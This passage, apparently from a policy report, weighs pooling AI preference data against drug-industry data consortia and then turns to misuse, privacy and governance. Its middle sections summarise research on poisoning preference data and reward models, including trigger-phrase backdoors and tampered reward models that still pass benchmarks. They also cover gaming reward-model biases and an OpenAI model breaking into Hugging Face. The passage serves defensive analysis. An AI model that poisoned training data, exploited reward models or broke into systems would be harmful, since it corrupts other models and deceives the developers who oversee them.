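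The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how far one AI company's failures damage the rest. Some failures help competitors, because users can leave a chatbot that insults people or invents facts for a rival, which has no financial reason to prevent that. The argument for sharing is strongest for rare, serious harms that the public would blame on AI in general. Even so, a developer could free-ride by leaving the sharing to others, since it benefits from safer rivals no matter who supplied the data. Free-riding is less of a problem when the developer has material that nobody else could supply.

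Anthropic's complaint about distillation supports sharing comparisons that teach refusal. The company warns that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its protections against bioweapons and cyberattacks. If rivals are copying the abilities without the safeguards, publishing these comparisons would let them restore some of the safeguards at little expense, and Anthropic would lose few sales. Publication would not affect developers that prefer to leave the safeguards out.

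## What drug-discovery consortia show

Drug companies guard their laboratory data closely, yet groups of them have jointly funded research since the 1990s. Their consortia are a useful test of the premise that pooling has sped up research in other fields, because they have tried two quite different designs. Some publish everything they produce, and have built large datasets cheaply. Others train joint models on data that never leaves its owner, which has improved their members' models a little. There is no good evidence yet that either design has brought medicines to patients sooner, and preference data differs in important ways from what drug companies share.

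### The SNP Consortium

Any two people's DNA is about 99.9% identical, but the remaining differences help explain why one person gets a disease or reacts badly to a drug and another does not. The simplest differences are single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. Each is a place where people differ in one of the genome's roughly three billion chemical letters. In the late 1990s, drug companies wanted a map of SNPs to use as markers. If a marker is much more common among people with diabetes than among others, a gene that affects diabetes may lie nearby.

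Morgan (2003), in *New Paradigms in Industry*, describes how drug companies came to share a map of genetic markers. Glaxo expected to spend about $250 million on a map of 150,000 markers, and every other company would have needed its own. In April 1999, ten companies set up a non-profit consortium with the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity where Morgan worked. Each company promised $3 million over two years and the Trust promised $14 million, according to a memo by the consortium's chairman published by the National Human Genome Research Institute (1999). These pledges totaled $44 million. IBM and Motorola, which wanted to put the markers on chips, later joined.

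By the end, the consortium had mapped well over a million markers (Morgan gives both 1.25 million and close to 1.5 million). It checked the data and posted it on a website about every three months, and members saw it at the same time as everyone else.

The companies' executives worried that an outsider might download the data, obtain a legal right over it and sell it back to them. The consortium therefore filed patent applications, solely to establish that it had found the markers first. Lawyers from every member, along with expensive outside lawyers, spent a long time working out this arrangement.

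Publication also reduced a legal risk. Morgan says that if the companies had shared the information they produced only among themselves, they could have run into trouble with American antitrust law. AI developers that share only within a members-only pool might face the same risk.

### Where the savings came from

Morgan's comparison makes the consortium look better than it should, because it compares Glaxo's forecast with the consortium's final result. The consortium planned to identify 300,000 markers and map at least 150,000 of them, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. With a budget of $44 million, that would have been about $290 per mapped marker, compared with about $1,670 in Glaxo's estimate. Dividing the same budget by the final 1.25 million markers gives about $35, but much of the further drop was due to the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence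 all human DNA.

When the consortium began, the public project had finished only about a fifth of its reference sequence, so laboratories had to read matching fragments of DNA from several people and compare them. By 2001 a draft of the whole sequence was nearly complete, and laboratories could read fragments at random and compare each with the draft, which was much cheaper. *The evolution of comparative genomics* (Mullikin, 2014) attributes the extra markers largely to the public project's acceleration. The public project also supplied nearly half of the candidate markers behind the often-quoted total of 1.4 million.

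Pooling explains only part of the saving. The $44 million paid for the whole job, so sharing the bill can't explain why the total was so much lower than Glaxo's estimate of $250 million. The laboratories may have worked more cheaply than Glaxo could, or Glaxo's estimate may have been too high. When the consortium began, Russo reported in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that a company working alone would have had to spend tens of millions of dollars.

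Pooling let each company get a $44 million map for $3 million. Ten separate maps at $44 million each would have cost $440 million. The saving was large, although the Trust, a charity, paid almost a third of the consortium's bill. Russo says the Trust's money helped persuade the companies to join.

The map was also useful. HapMap, a later public project, added another six million markers, and Mullikin credits both projects and cheaper testing with making possible the large studies that look for links between genes and diseases. HapMap would probably have found most of the consortium's markers anyway, so the main benefit was having them a few years earlier.

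### Publishing protein structures

The Wellcome Trust and several drug companies next applied the idea to proteins. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design a drug more easily if they know the protein's three-dimensional shape. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), founded in 2004, works out and publishes these shapes.

The Structural Genomics Consortium has a stricter rule on patents than the SNP Consortium. It promises to release its results promptly and not to patent any of them, even defensively. According to UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships*, companies that pay for the work get no early access, but they can nominate proteins for the consortium to work on. This is a good example of what Olson called a selective incentive, because only members can nominate proteins, while anyone can use the structures. Members of a preference-data pool could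 similarly nominate subjects on which to collect comparisons.

In one three-year period, the SGC published more than 550 structures, about a quarter of the new human protein structures added to the public Protein Data Bank (*Bermuda Principles meet structural biology*). The archive now holds around 250,000 structures, and developers used it to train AlphaFold, the AI system that learned to predict protein shapes. This is probably the strongest example of shared data speeding up AI research. But laboratories took decades to build the archive, and the SGC was one of many contributors.

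Both consortia followed a precedent from the Human Genome Project, which had its laboratories publish new DNA sequences every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to biologists studying a small worm, who shared unfinished data to check its quality and coordinate their work. Several governments' policies conflicted with daily release. The rule survived partly because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so laboratories that wanted to take part had to accept it. No funder has such influence over the leading AI companies, which pay for their own data.

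### Joint models from private data

Over decades, drug companies have tested millions of compounds in assays, laboratory tests that measure, for example, whether a compound blocks a certain protein. They train models on the results to predict how untested compounds will behave. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) explains that companies treat this data as a trade secret because patents do not yet cover most of it.

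MELLODY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, tried to get around this with federated learning, in which several data owners train a common model and share only model updates. The European Union and the participating companies funded it with €18 million, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The ten drug companies included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. Their data covered more than 21 million compounds and 40,000 assays, with over 2.6 billion results. Most of these results came from quick screening tests that served as background data, and only about 100 million came from the assays the project wanted to predict.

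The training worked as follows.

1. Each company prepared its data on its own computers, using a common manual. Software turned every compound into a "fingerprint", a long list of ones and zeros that records which chemical fragments it contains. The company removed the names of its assays.
2. Each company trained a copy of a neural network with two parts. The trunk turned a fingerprint into a general description of the compound, and the head turned that description into predictions for the company's own assays.
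3. In every round, each company calculated how the trunk should change to reduce the errors on its own data. A cryptographic method then added the ten changes together without revealing any one of them.
4. All the companies received the same updated trunk. Each kept its head private.

In symbols, company *p* predicts the results for a compound *x* as

prediction = head_p(trunk(x))

and in each round the trunk changes in proportion to

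g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀

where g is the change that one company's data calls for. Suppose there were only three companies, and their data called for changes of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 to one of the trunk's numbers. The server would learn only that the total was +0.5.

The cryptography was necessary because updates can reveal data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that someone who saw a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the company had used a particular compound. Once the updates were combined, a participant might still discover that some company had used the compound, but not which one.

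The private heads solved a problem that would also arise with preference data. Two companies may study the same protein but measure a compound's effect on it in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable. In MELLODDY, the companies shared what the model learned about chemistry in general while each kept its own way of measuring, without forcing the results onto a common scale.

### What the companies gained

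The project's main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that all ten companies' models improved. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, call the gains modest. They put them at about 4% on the project's measure of accuracy for predicting whether a compound will be active, and about 2% on its measure for predicting quantities. A 4% gain would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.62.

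The models could also make confident predictions for a larger share of compounds. An interim assessment found that this share, called coverage, rose by a median of 5.5% and by up to 9.7% (*Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning*, 2022). Most of the new confident predictions were that a compound would be inactive, according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist whom the project's leader once supervised. Such predictions are still useful because they help chemists decide which compounds not to make.

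More data kept improving the models, but by less and less. The gains were much larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. In *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix*, published by the software company Apheris, the scientist who led AstraZeneca's part of the project argues that the benefit came more from companies measuring similar things than from the amount of data. Apheris sells a service based on this idea, but the gains reported in the original paper fit the scientist's argument.

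Companies that contributed little data gained more than those that contributed a lot. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, says in Amsen's *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026). This matches the precompetitive test's prediction that a leading AI developer would gain little from sharing, because its own data already gives it most of the benefit.

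The effort was considerable for gains of this size. The second full-scale run took three months and transferred more than 700,000 gigabytes of data, according to Kubermatic, a technical partner. The project's report to the European Union, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes better predictions as the most realistic short-term indicator of more efficient drug discovery. The project therefore showed that ten rivals could train a model together and all get a better one, but it did not show that they found better drugs.

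### Sharing safety data

Members of another European project, eTRANSAFE, cooperated more simply, by sharing more than 10,000 drug safety studies. This was easier because knowing that a chemical is toxic helps every company avoid harm and reveals little about anyone's next product.

Four members, BASF, Merck Healthcare KGaA, Novartis and Sanofi, then tried pooling models. They considered ten kinds of toxicity data and chose the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, because they all had enough results from comparable experiments. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how each company trained a model on its own compounds and sent the others only a small file of the model's numbers. The files were plain text, so anyone at the company could check them for secrets before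 they were sent.

The researchers combined the four models by voting, under two rules. The first counted a chemical as dangerous if any model flagged it, which misses few dangerous chemicals but raises more false alarms. The second required at least three of the four models to agree. The researchers tested the combinations on 2,442 chemicals from published research, excluding any that a company had used in training. The combined models did slightly better than the best single model and much better than the worst.

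So the company with the best model again gained least. But sharing took little effort, since the method needed only free software and some small files. A pool of reward models could start the same way, with each developer contributing a model that judges one clearly defined safety question.

### What drug companies are doing now

Drug companies have continued with both designs. Most of the projects below appear in Amsen's survey of April 2026.

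| Project | What participants do | Who can use the result | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuneLab | Use Eli Lilly's models and let Lilly train them on their data | Companies that Lilly accepts | About 50 accepted from more than 600 applicants |
| FAITE | Train models for antibodies and other biological drugs on private data | Participants | Pilot with five companies |
| Apheris ADMET Network | Train models of how the body handles a drug on private data | Members | Five companies, with two more joining |
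| AI Structural Biology Network | Train OpenFold3, a public model of protein structure, on private data | Anyone | Agreed with OpenFold's developers |
| Ligand-AI | Measure how proteins interact with small molecules | Anyone | Recently launched |
| OpenBind | Work out the structures of proteins attached to small molecules | Anyone | First structures still to come in April |

TuneLab most closely resembles what a leading AI developer might offer. Lilly built the models, and smaller companies get access by contributing data instead of money. Lilly interviews applicants about the quality of their science, partly to avoid MELLODDY's problem of unequal contributions. The arrangement gives the leading company a reason to take part, but it leaves that company in charge of the shared models.

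Some people who worked on MELLODDY now favour publishing new data. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca told Amsen that more complex federated learning might be less useful than jointly generating data for the public domain. Companies' existing records cover a narrow range of molecules and contain too few failed experiments, so training on more of them adds little variety. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, which Pfizer and the SGC lead.

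AI developers could draw a similar conclusion, because members of a pool that collects new comparisons can agree on the instructions and the licence before collection starts.

Even so, drug companies are still not open in general. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review from October 2026, they are often unwilling to share their compound libraries, even the compounds that have failed. Aled Edwards, who runs the SGC, also expects only a modest gain in speed. He told Amsen that developing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years and that AI tools might shorten the first year to six months.

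### Evidence from natural experiments

These projects can't show what would have happened without them. Economists have come closer by studying cases in which similar pieces of knowledge were open or restricted for reasons largely unrelated to their usefulness.

The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. It sequenced some genes first, and for up to two years it charged companies for commercial use of those sequences. Academic researchers could use them for free but could not pass them on. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with genes that had been public from the start, and followed Celera's genes before and after the restrictions ended. The restrictions reduced later research and product development, such as new diagnostic tests, by about 20–30%. The affected genes had still not caught up years after they became public.

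Some of that work may have moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20–30%. But the study is good evidence that even a short and fairly mild restriction can affect what people choose to work on.

In 2019, Bhaven Sampat and Williams reached a different result for patents. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so whether a gene was patented depended partly on luck. On average, patents had no measurable effect on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

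The two results are compatible. A patent limits what people may do with a gene, but the application publishes the sequence. Celera's contracts limited access to the information itself. Private preference data is closer to the Celera case, but more restricted, because outsiders can't see it at all. If the comparison holds, secrecy probably holds back other people's research more than ownership does, and a developer could help researchers considerably by publishing data under a licence that reserves some commercial rights.

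The third study looked at research mice. The chemical company DuPont held rights over two technologies for engineering mice, one to make them prone to cancer and the other to switch genes on or off in chosen tissues. It set conditions that many academic scientists found burdensome. In 1998 and 1999, the National Institutes of Health negotiated much easier terms. Fiona Murray and colleagues measured how often scientists built on earlier papers about these mice before and after the change, and did the same for papers about other laboratory mice that the agreements did not affect.

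Research using the newly accessible mice increased. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with the mice before, and they took the research in new directions. Scientists also kept creating new kinds of mice, so greater openness did not seem to discourage them.

The mouse study is a point in favour of publishing preference data instead of limiting it to members, because a club of large developers would leave out the kind of newcomers who accounted for much of the benefit in that study. It is weaker evidence on whether companies would keep paying for something their rivals got free, because many of the people who created the mice were academics, who gain reputation when others use their work.

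### Failures that go unreported

Most of the evidence about consortia comes from people who run or pay for them. Morgan worked for a funder of the SNP Consortium. MELLODDY's participants wrote its main papers. The SGC commissioned RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*. Many of the speakers at the 2010 workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* worked for drug companies or led collaborative projects.

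People involved in these projects know them best, and some are frank about the problems, as Buchanan is about MELLODDY. But companies that meet for a year and fail to agree on a contract have little reason to write a paper about it. Suppose five of 20 attempted consortia succeeded, and the public record covered all five but only one of the failures. A reader would see a success rate of 83%, when the true rate was 25%.

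Nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts to pool data in drug discovery. The successful consortia therefore show that rivals can do it under the right conditions, but give little idea of how likely a new pool is to work.

### How far the comparison holds

Preference data has less in common with genetic markers than with assay results.

| | Genetic markers | Assay results | Preference data |
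|---|---|---|---|
| What a record depends on | Human DNA | The compound and the company's way of testing it | The answers, the annotator and the instructions |
| How long it stays useful | Indefinitely | Often decades | Less and less as models improve |
| Who can use it | Every drug company | Mainly companies running similar tests | Many developers, but best for similar models |
| Time until it affects a product | Often more than ten years | Several years | Weeks or months |

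Any competent laboratory can check whether a genetic marker is genuine. When scientists retested about 1,600 of the SNP Consortium's markers, 95% were genuine. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another's preference judgements about 73% of the time, and many of their disagreements had no correct answer. A preference pool would therefore need to spend more than the SNP Consortium did on checking its data and recording how people reached their judgements.

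Every company could also use the same complete map of markers, so a company that paid $3 million no longer needed to make its own. But a developer that joined a preference-data pool would still have to collect some comparisons, because preference data becomes outdated and works best for the model whose answers were compared.

The most important difference is how close the data is to a product. Companies with the same genetic map still needed years of separate work before any could sell a drug, so helping a rival did them little harm. They could also patent the resulting drug. Morgan opposed patents on the human sequence but supported them on treatments developed from it. An AI developer can train on new comparisons within weeks, and it relies mainly on secrecy to stop rivals from copying the result. The SNP Consortium is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would share data that improves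 their products.

Some AI materials are more like markers. A factual question with a checkable answer is equally valid for every developer, and a collection of prompts doesn't depend on any one model. Comparisons that teach a model to refuse plainly dangerous requests are less like markers because they involve judgement, but they resemble the safety data in eTRANSAFE.

MELLODDY is the better guide for ordinary preference data. Its members' data depended on their own methods, and they still learned something from one another. But they gained only a few percent, the largest contributors gained least, and the most useful overlap was in safety and other concerns they all shared. AI developers that tried the same technique might see a similar pattern.

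Direct evidence from AI should count for more than these comparisons, and some of it is more encouraging. Cleaning public preference data improved Skywork's reward models much more than federated learning improved MELLODDY's models, although the measures differ. Skywork could correct wrong labels because it could read every record. MELLODDY's companies could not inspect one another's data, so they had to trust each other to clean it.

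## Misuse, tampering and privacy

Skywork could correct public preference data because the data was open, but people with bad intentions can read it too. The last premise of the case for pooling is that this openness does more good than harm. That looks right for ordinary preference data, provided somebody checks it for tampering and removes personal details. It is probably wrong for expert judgements about biological weapons and hacking, which could give attackers something that freely available models lack.

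### What a pool would add for an attacker

Data that marks harmful answers also contains them, and someone could use a signal for good behaviour to train a model to behave badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that did this by accident and produced "maximally bad output".

How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model adds very little risk if its abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models, so it benefits from measuring risk this way, but the reasoning is sound.

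By this measure, everyday safety data is low-risk. Anthropic's 2022 dataset contains many harmful replies, and anyone has been able to download it for more than four years. Attackers can also download models that already answer harmful questions, so a pool of ordinary refusals would help them very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that people had already published many versions of open-weight models with the safeguards disabled, and it put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

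One weakness of the argument is that small increases in risk accumulate. If 35 successive releases each raise a risk by 2%, together they double it, even though each one looked acceptable. Developers also seldom measure marginal risk properly. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was available before, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the extra risk from open-weight models unclear.

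Expert data on biological hazards is different because developers can keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering dangerous material from the text it first learns from. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. AISI also ranks it as one of the two most important techniques. But the defence weakens if users can supply the missing material themselves, and they could get it from a public pool of virologists' comparisons.

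Some evidence suggests that leaving out data makes models less capable. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It did poorly on human viruses, but improved when some of the same researchers trained it further on the kind of data that was missing. However, Evo 2 learns from genetic sequences, whereas preference data for a chatbot would consist of written answers.

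Evidence from chatbots, however, suggests that experts' comparisons may add little to what open models already know. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risks, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But developers pay experts mainly to judge questions that their models still get wrong, so the experts' comparisons would tend to cover what open models lack.

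AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to restricting open models without confident evidence of harm. It points out that other barriers remain, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and says that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That last claim is now harder to defend for hacking, since an OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face. Hackers also need few physical materials, so they could use expert judgements of which attacks work almost immediately. The argument is persuasive for whole models, which have many legitimate uses, but weaker for a narrow set of expert comparisons that few developers need and that a pool could supply to them privately.

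### Repairing and exploiting a public reward model

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can find out what it wrongly rewards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as new biases towards the styles of particular models and answers in a certain position. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six likely weaknesses in one public reward model from only 50 pairs of answers, including higher scores for padding and prestigious-sounding language.

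The same findings can help people repair reward models. *RewardExplainer* used its list to create new training data, which made three reward models harder to fool while largely preserving their general ability. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts a reward model's final layer, which produces the score. Across five reward models, this raised average results on three bias tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The researchers built one of those tests from Arena's 140,000 public conversations, so open data helped them check the repairs.

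People can also use a list of a reward model's flaws to write bad answers that score well. A developer could use it to raise its model's rank on a leaderboard, and an advertiser could use it to write text that an automatic judge will prefer.

Computer security researchers have argued for decades over a similar problem, whether to publish software flaws. Supporters say that attackers will find the flaws anyway and that publicity forces companies to fix them. Opponents say that publication helps attackers who would never have found them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) concludes that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. The balance depends largely on whether an adequate defence exists and whether others would discover the flaw independently.

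Keeping a reward model secret probably does little to stop attackers from discovering its weaknesses independently. Reward models so commonly favor length and flattery that an attacker could guess these weaknesses without seeing the model. Less obvious flaws may not carry over from one model to another, since *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found stark differences among ten open reward models, even between some from the same developer. An attacker who studied a public reward model would therefore learn only part of what works on a private one.

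Reward models are harder to defend than software. Fein and colleagues could correct simple biases easily, but their method did not work well on others. Repairing a reward model also doesn't fix copies that have already been downloaded, or policies trained on those copies. The usual compromise in security would suit a pool well: researchers tell the owner about a flaw privately and publish it once there has been time for a repair. With that precaution, openness seems better for everyday reward models, because their flaws mostly lead to poor answers and developers have good reason to fix them.

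### How little bad data it takes

If a pool accepts outside contributions, someone can add records designed to corrupt models, which researchers call poisoning. A poisoner can make the bad records support one another, so reward models' tolerance of random mistakes is little reassurance.

The most worrying result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text with a few corrupted documents mixed in. About 250 corrupted documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. The number of bad examples also mattered more than their share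 when the researchers tried to undo a finished model's refusals by training it further.

A pool's size therefore doesn't make it safe. In a collection as large as Skywork's 26 million pairs, 250 records would be about one in 100,000, far too few for a random spot check to find reliably.

Preference data may be harder to poison than ordinary text. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could only write prompts and rate a model's answers. About 100 malicious ratings, even when mixed with 10,000 honest ones, raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which a small model chose false financial news from 34% to 73%. But the model seldom repeated false claims when it answered in its own words. In one preliminary test, only 16% of answers were affected even though half of the 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60%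 of open-ended answers when 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious. The risk of poisoning is most relevant to websites that collect votes from the public, such as Arena and the French government's site.

The harm from corrupted preference data also depends on the training method. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrupting 5% of a reward model's data had little effect on the policy trained with it, while 2% was enough to compromise a policy trained directly on preferences with DPO. But the attack on the reward model succeeded when the examples the policy had imitated earlier were also corrupted, even though clean preference training would have suppressed the damage from those examples. A pool that audits only its own data therefore can't guarantee that its members' models are safe.

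There is some theoretical evidence that poisoning is difficult, but it is not very reassuring. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false preferences may need a large number of them, but it also cites a later method that needs fewer because it carefully chooses which existing judgements to reverse.

Reward models can also be tampered with after they are trained. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained Skywork's Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical or financial advice. The original model never preferred the harmful answer in their test. The altered versions preferred it in 86–97% of cases in subjects they had not been trained on, such as law and home safety. The altered versions' scores on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to about 79,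 still slightly above Skywork's unaltered Qwen-based model. A developer that chose reward models by benchmark score alone could easily pick an altered one.

The average difference in score between sound and harmful advice also shrank from about 37 points to about 3, which might reveal the tampering. But it shrank just as much in a harmless version that the researchers had trained to prefer politeness, so the change could show that someone had retrained a reward model but not why.

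### Protecting a pool from tampering

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies, recommends keeping a permanent record of where data came from and every later change. Whoever makes a change should sign it digitally, and the guidance lists RLHF data among the material to protect this way. Each file should also have a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. These measures would let a pool trace a bad batch to its source and tell members which versions contain it. They would also protect reward models from secret alteration after publication. A signature identifies the contributor and shows that the data is unchanged, but it can't show that the contributor was honest.

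The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the bad examples. Results published five months later by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on that advice, because far more clean text did not protect their larger models. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data after the poisoning weakened the effect, but slowly.

Checking whether other people agree with a judgement is more promising. Skywork's method of comparing labels with a trusted reward model would probably also catch crude reversals. Agreement checks work only if the people checking are independent, because members of an organised group will agree with one another. A pool should therefore assign records to annotators at random rather than let them choose.

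Such checks can also remove honest disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two preference datasets and found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but a filter with that much influence partly determines which values the model learns. The operators of a pool should keep the removed records so that others can review the decision.

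Knowing who the contributors are is probably the strongest protection. An organisation that signs a contract has a reputation to lose. A pool can also limit how much of its data on any subject comes from one source, test new contributors on questions with known answers, and hold back their data until after an audit. These measures would exclude some useful volunteers, so a pool could put their records in a separate collection and move them into the main pool after checking them.

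Transparency and privacy both conflict with this protection. Publishing sources and filtering tools lets outsiders find mistakes, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that attackers could use the same information to get past the filters. How much it would help them is unknown. Federated learning would make a poisoned contribution harder to find, since members can't read one another's records.

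### Conversations that identify people

Real conversations make good preference data because they show what people ask, but they are hard to share safely. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats, and used software to remove names, email addresses and similar details. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that later studies still found sensitive information in the collection. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that the arrangement may have encouraged people to use the service for sensitive or forbidden purposes.

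WildChat also replaced each user's IP address with a code. *WildFeedback* (2024) points out that these codes, combined with browser details, could let researchers link conversations by the same person. Someone who mentions a rare illness in one conversation and an employer in another might be identifiable from the two together. Software that searches for names would also miss identifying details such as a user's remark that they are the only vet in a certain village.

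User consent solves only part of the privacy problem. A user can agree to publish a conversation about a sister's divorce without the sister's consent. People who accept research use may also object to a company training a product on their words.

In Europe, these are also legal problems. The General Data Protection Regulation covers information that someone could reasonably link to a living person, even if a code has replaced the name. An organisation needs a legal basis for using this information, such as consent, and must meet stricter conditions for details of health, religion or sex life. People can withdraw their consent and often have their data deleted, and an organisation that has passed the data on must normally tell the recipients about the deletion. A pool with registered members could do this, but the publisher of an anonymous download could not. Deleting a record would also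 not remove its influence from models already trained on it.

Annotators can be identifiable too. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 had only about 83 annotators per country or region on average. A record that gave an annotator's country, profession and language might fit only one person, and would then reveal that person's opinions on every question they judged. Publishing each judgement with a profile is therefore risky, but researchers need the profiles to study disagreement. A pool could publish the judgements with only broad groups, such as a region and an age range, and keep the full profiles for registered researchers.

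The security agencies also recommend masking, which replaces personal details with realistic false ones. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, but the noise can make the trained model less accurate. For many purposes, it would be simpler to pay people to write prompts about invented situations under a contract that permits publication.

### Which material to open and which to restrict

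The risks differ so much between kinds of material that one rule for a whole pool would be either too loose or too strict. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for AI models and proposes release tiers based on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI took this approach with its GLM-5.3 model, giving it first to vetted security partners for testing, then widening access, and finally publishing the weights.

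Three levels of access would probably be enough for a preference-data pool. Anyone could download open material. The second level would be for registered users, who would prove who they are, accept conditions and let the pool record what they download. Restricted material would require approval for a particular project.

| Material | Access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written prompts, annotator guidelines and methods | Open | They are useful to every developer and expose no private conversations |
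| Everyday comparisons, including ordinary refusals | Open | Attackers can already download models that give harmful answers |
| Reward models trained on everyday comparisons | Open | Outsiders can find and repair their flaws |
| Newly discovered flaws in reward models | Registered, then open | Owners need time to make repairs |
| Real users' conversations | Registered | The pool can pass on requests for deletion |
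| Annotators' full profiles | Registered | Combined details could identify them |
| Expert comparisons on biological or cyber hazards, and reward models trained on them | Restricted | They could supply knowledge that open models lack |
| Hidden tests | Restricted | A leak would make them useless |

Even an ordinary refusal belongs with the restricted material if the rejected answer beside it contains real instructions for causing serious harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends classifying biological training data by risk and excluding the most sensitive. A pool would need to screen contributions the same way before anyone could download them.

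*BioTIER* (2026) goes further for the most dangerous biological content. It recommends that developers remove this content from training data and that models refuse to discuss it with almost everyone. It would give verified scientists access to a second category and leave the rest unrestricted. The paper notes that related fields have checks based on a user's institution, but that nobody has introduced them systematically for AI and biology.

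A pool could adapt the detailed system that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data on viruses. It has five levels, and the lowest, which has no restrictions, covers the vast majority of biological data. At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing environment and take away only results that had passed a check. The environment could also prevent them from removing models trained on the most hazardous data. This would suit research on expert comparisons, but a company would have difficulty training a commercial model this way, because the company would have to bring its own model into the environment and might not be able to take the trained version out.

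Restrictions can also obstruct legitimate work. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines for these decisions and a right of appeal to a neutral body. A pool that adopted both could reasonably start with tighter access to doubtful material and loosen it later, since a dataset can't be recalled once it is public.

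## Ways to organise and pay for a pool

Somebody has to manage access to a pool, pay for its data and make sure the pool is legal. Developers or governments could arrange this in at least five ways. The cost would be modest for large companies, and competition law is probably less of an obstacle to a formal data pool than the current debate about cooperation between AI companies suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint body, but it would work on standards and testing, and published accounts of it don't mention preference data or reward models.

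### Five designs

| Design | Who pays | Who gets access | What limits free-riding | What developers reveal | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release by a donor | The donor | Anyone | Nothing, so the donor has to benefit in other ways | Whatever the donor publishes | NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets |
| Members' club | Members | Members | Outsiders get nothing | Their data, to their rivals | Frontier Model Forum |
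| Neutral body that holds the data | Members, charities or governments | Users the body approves | The body can require contributions | Their data, to the body's staff | MLCommons |
| Federated training | Members | Members | Only participants get the model | Model updates and the finished model | MELLODDY, in drug discovery |
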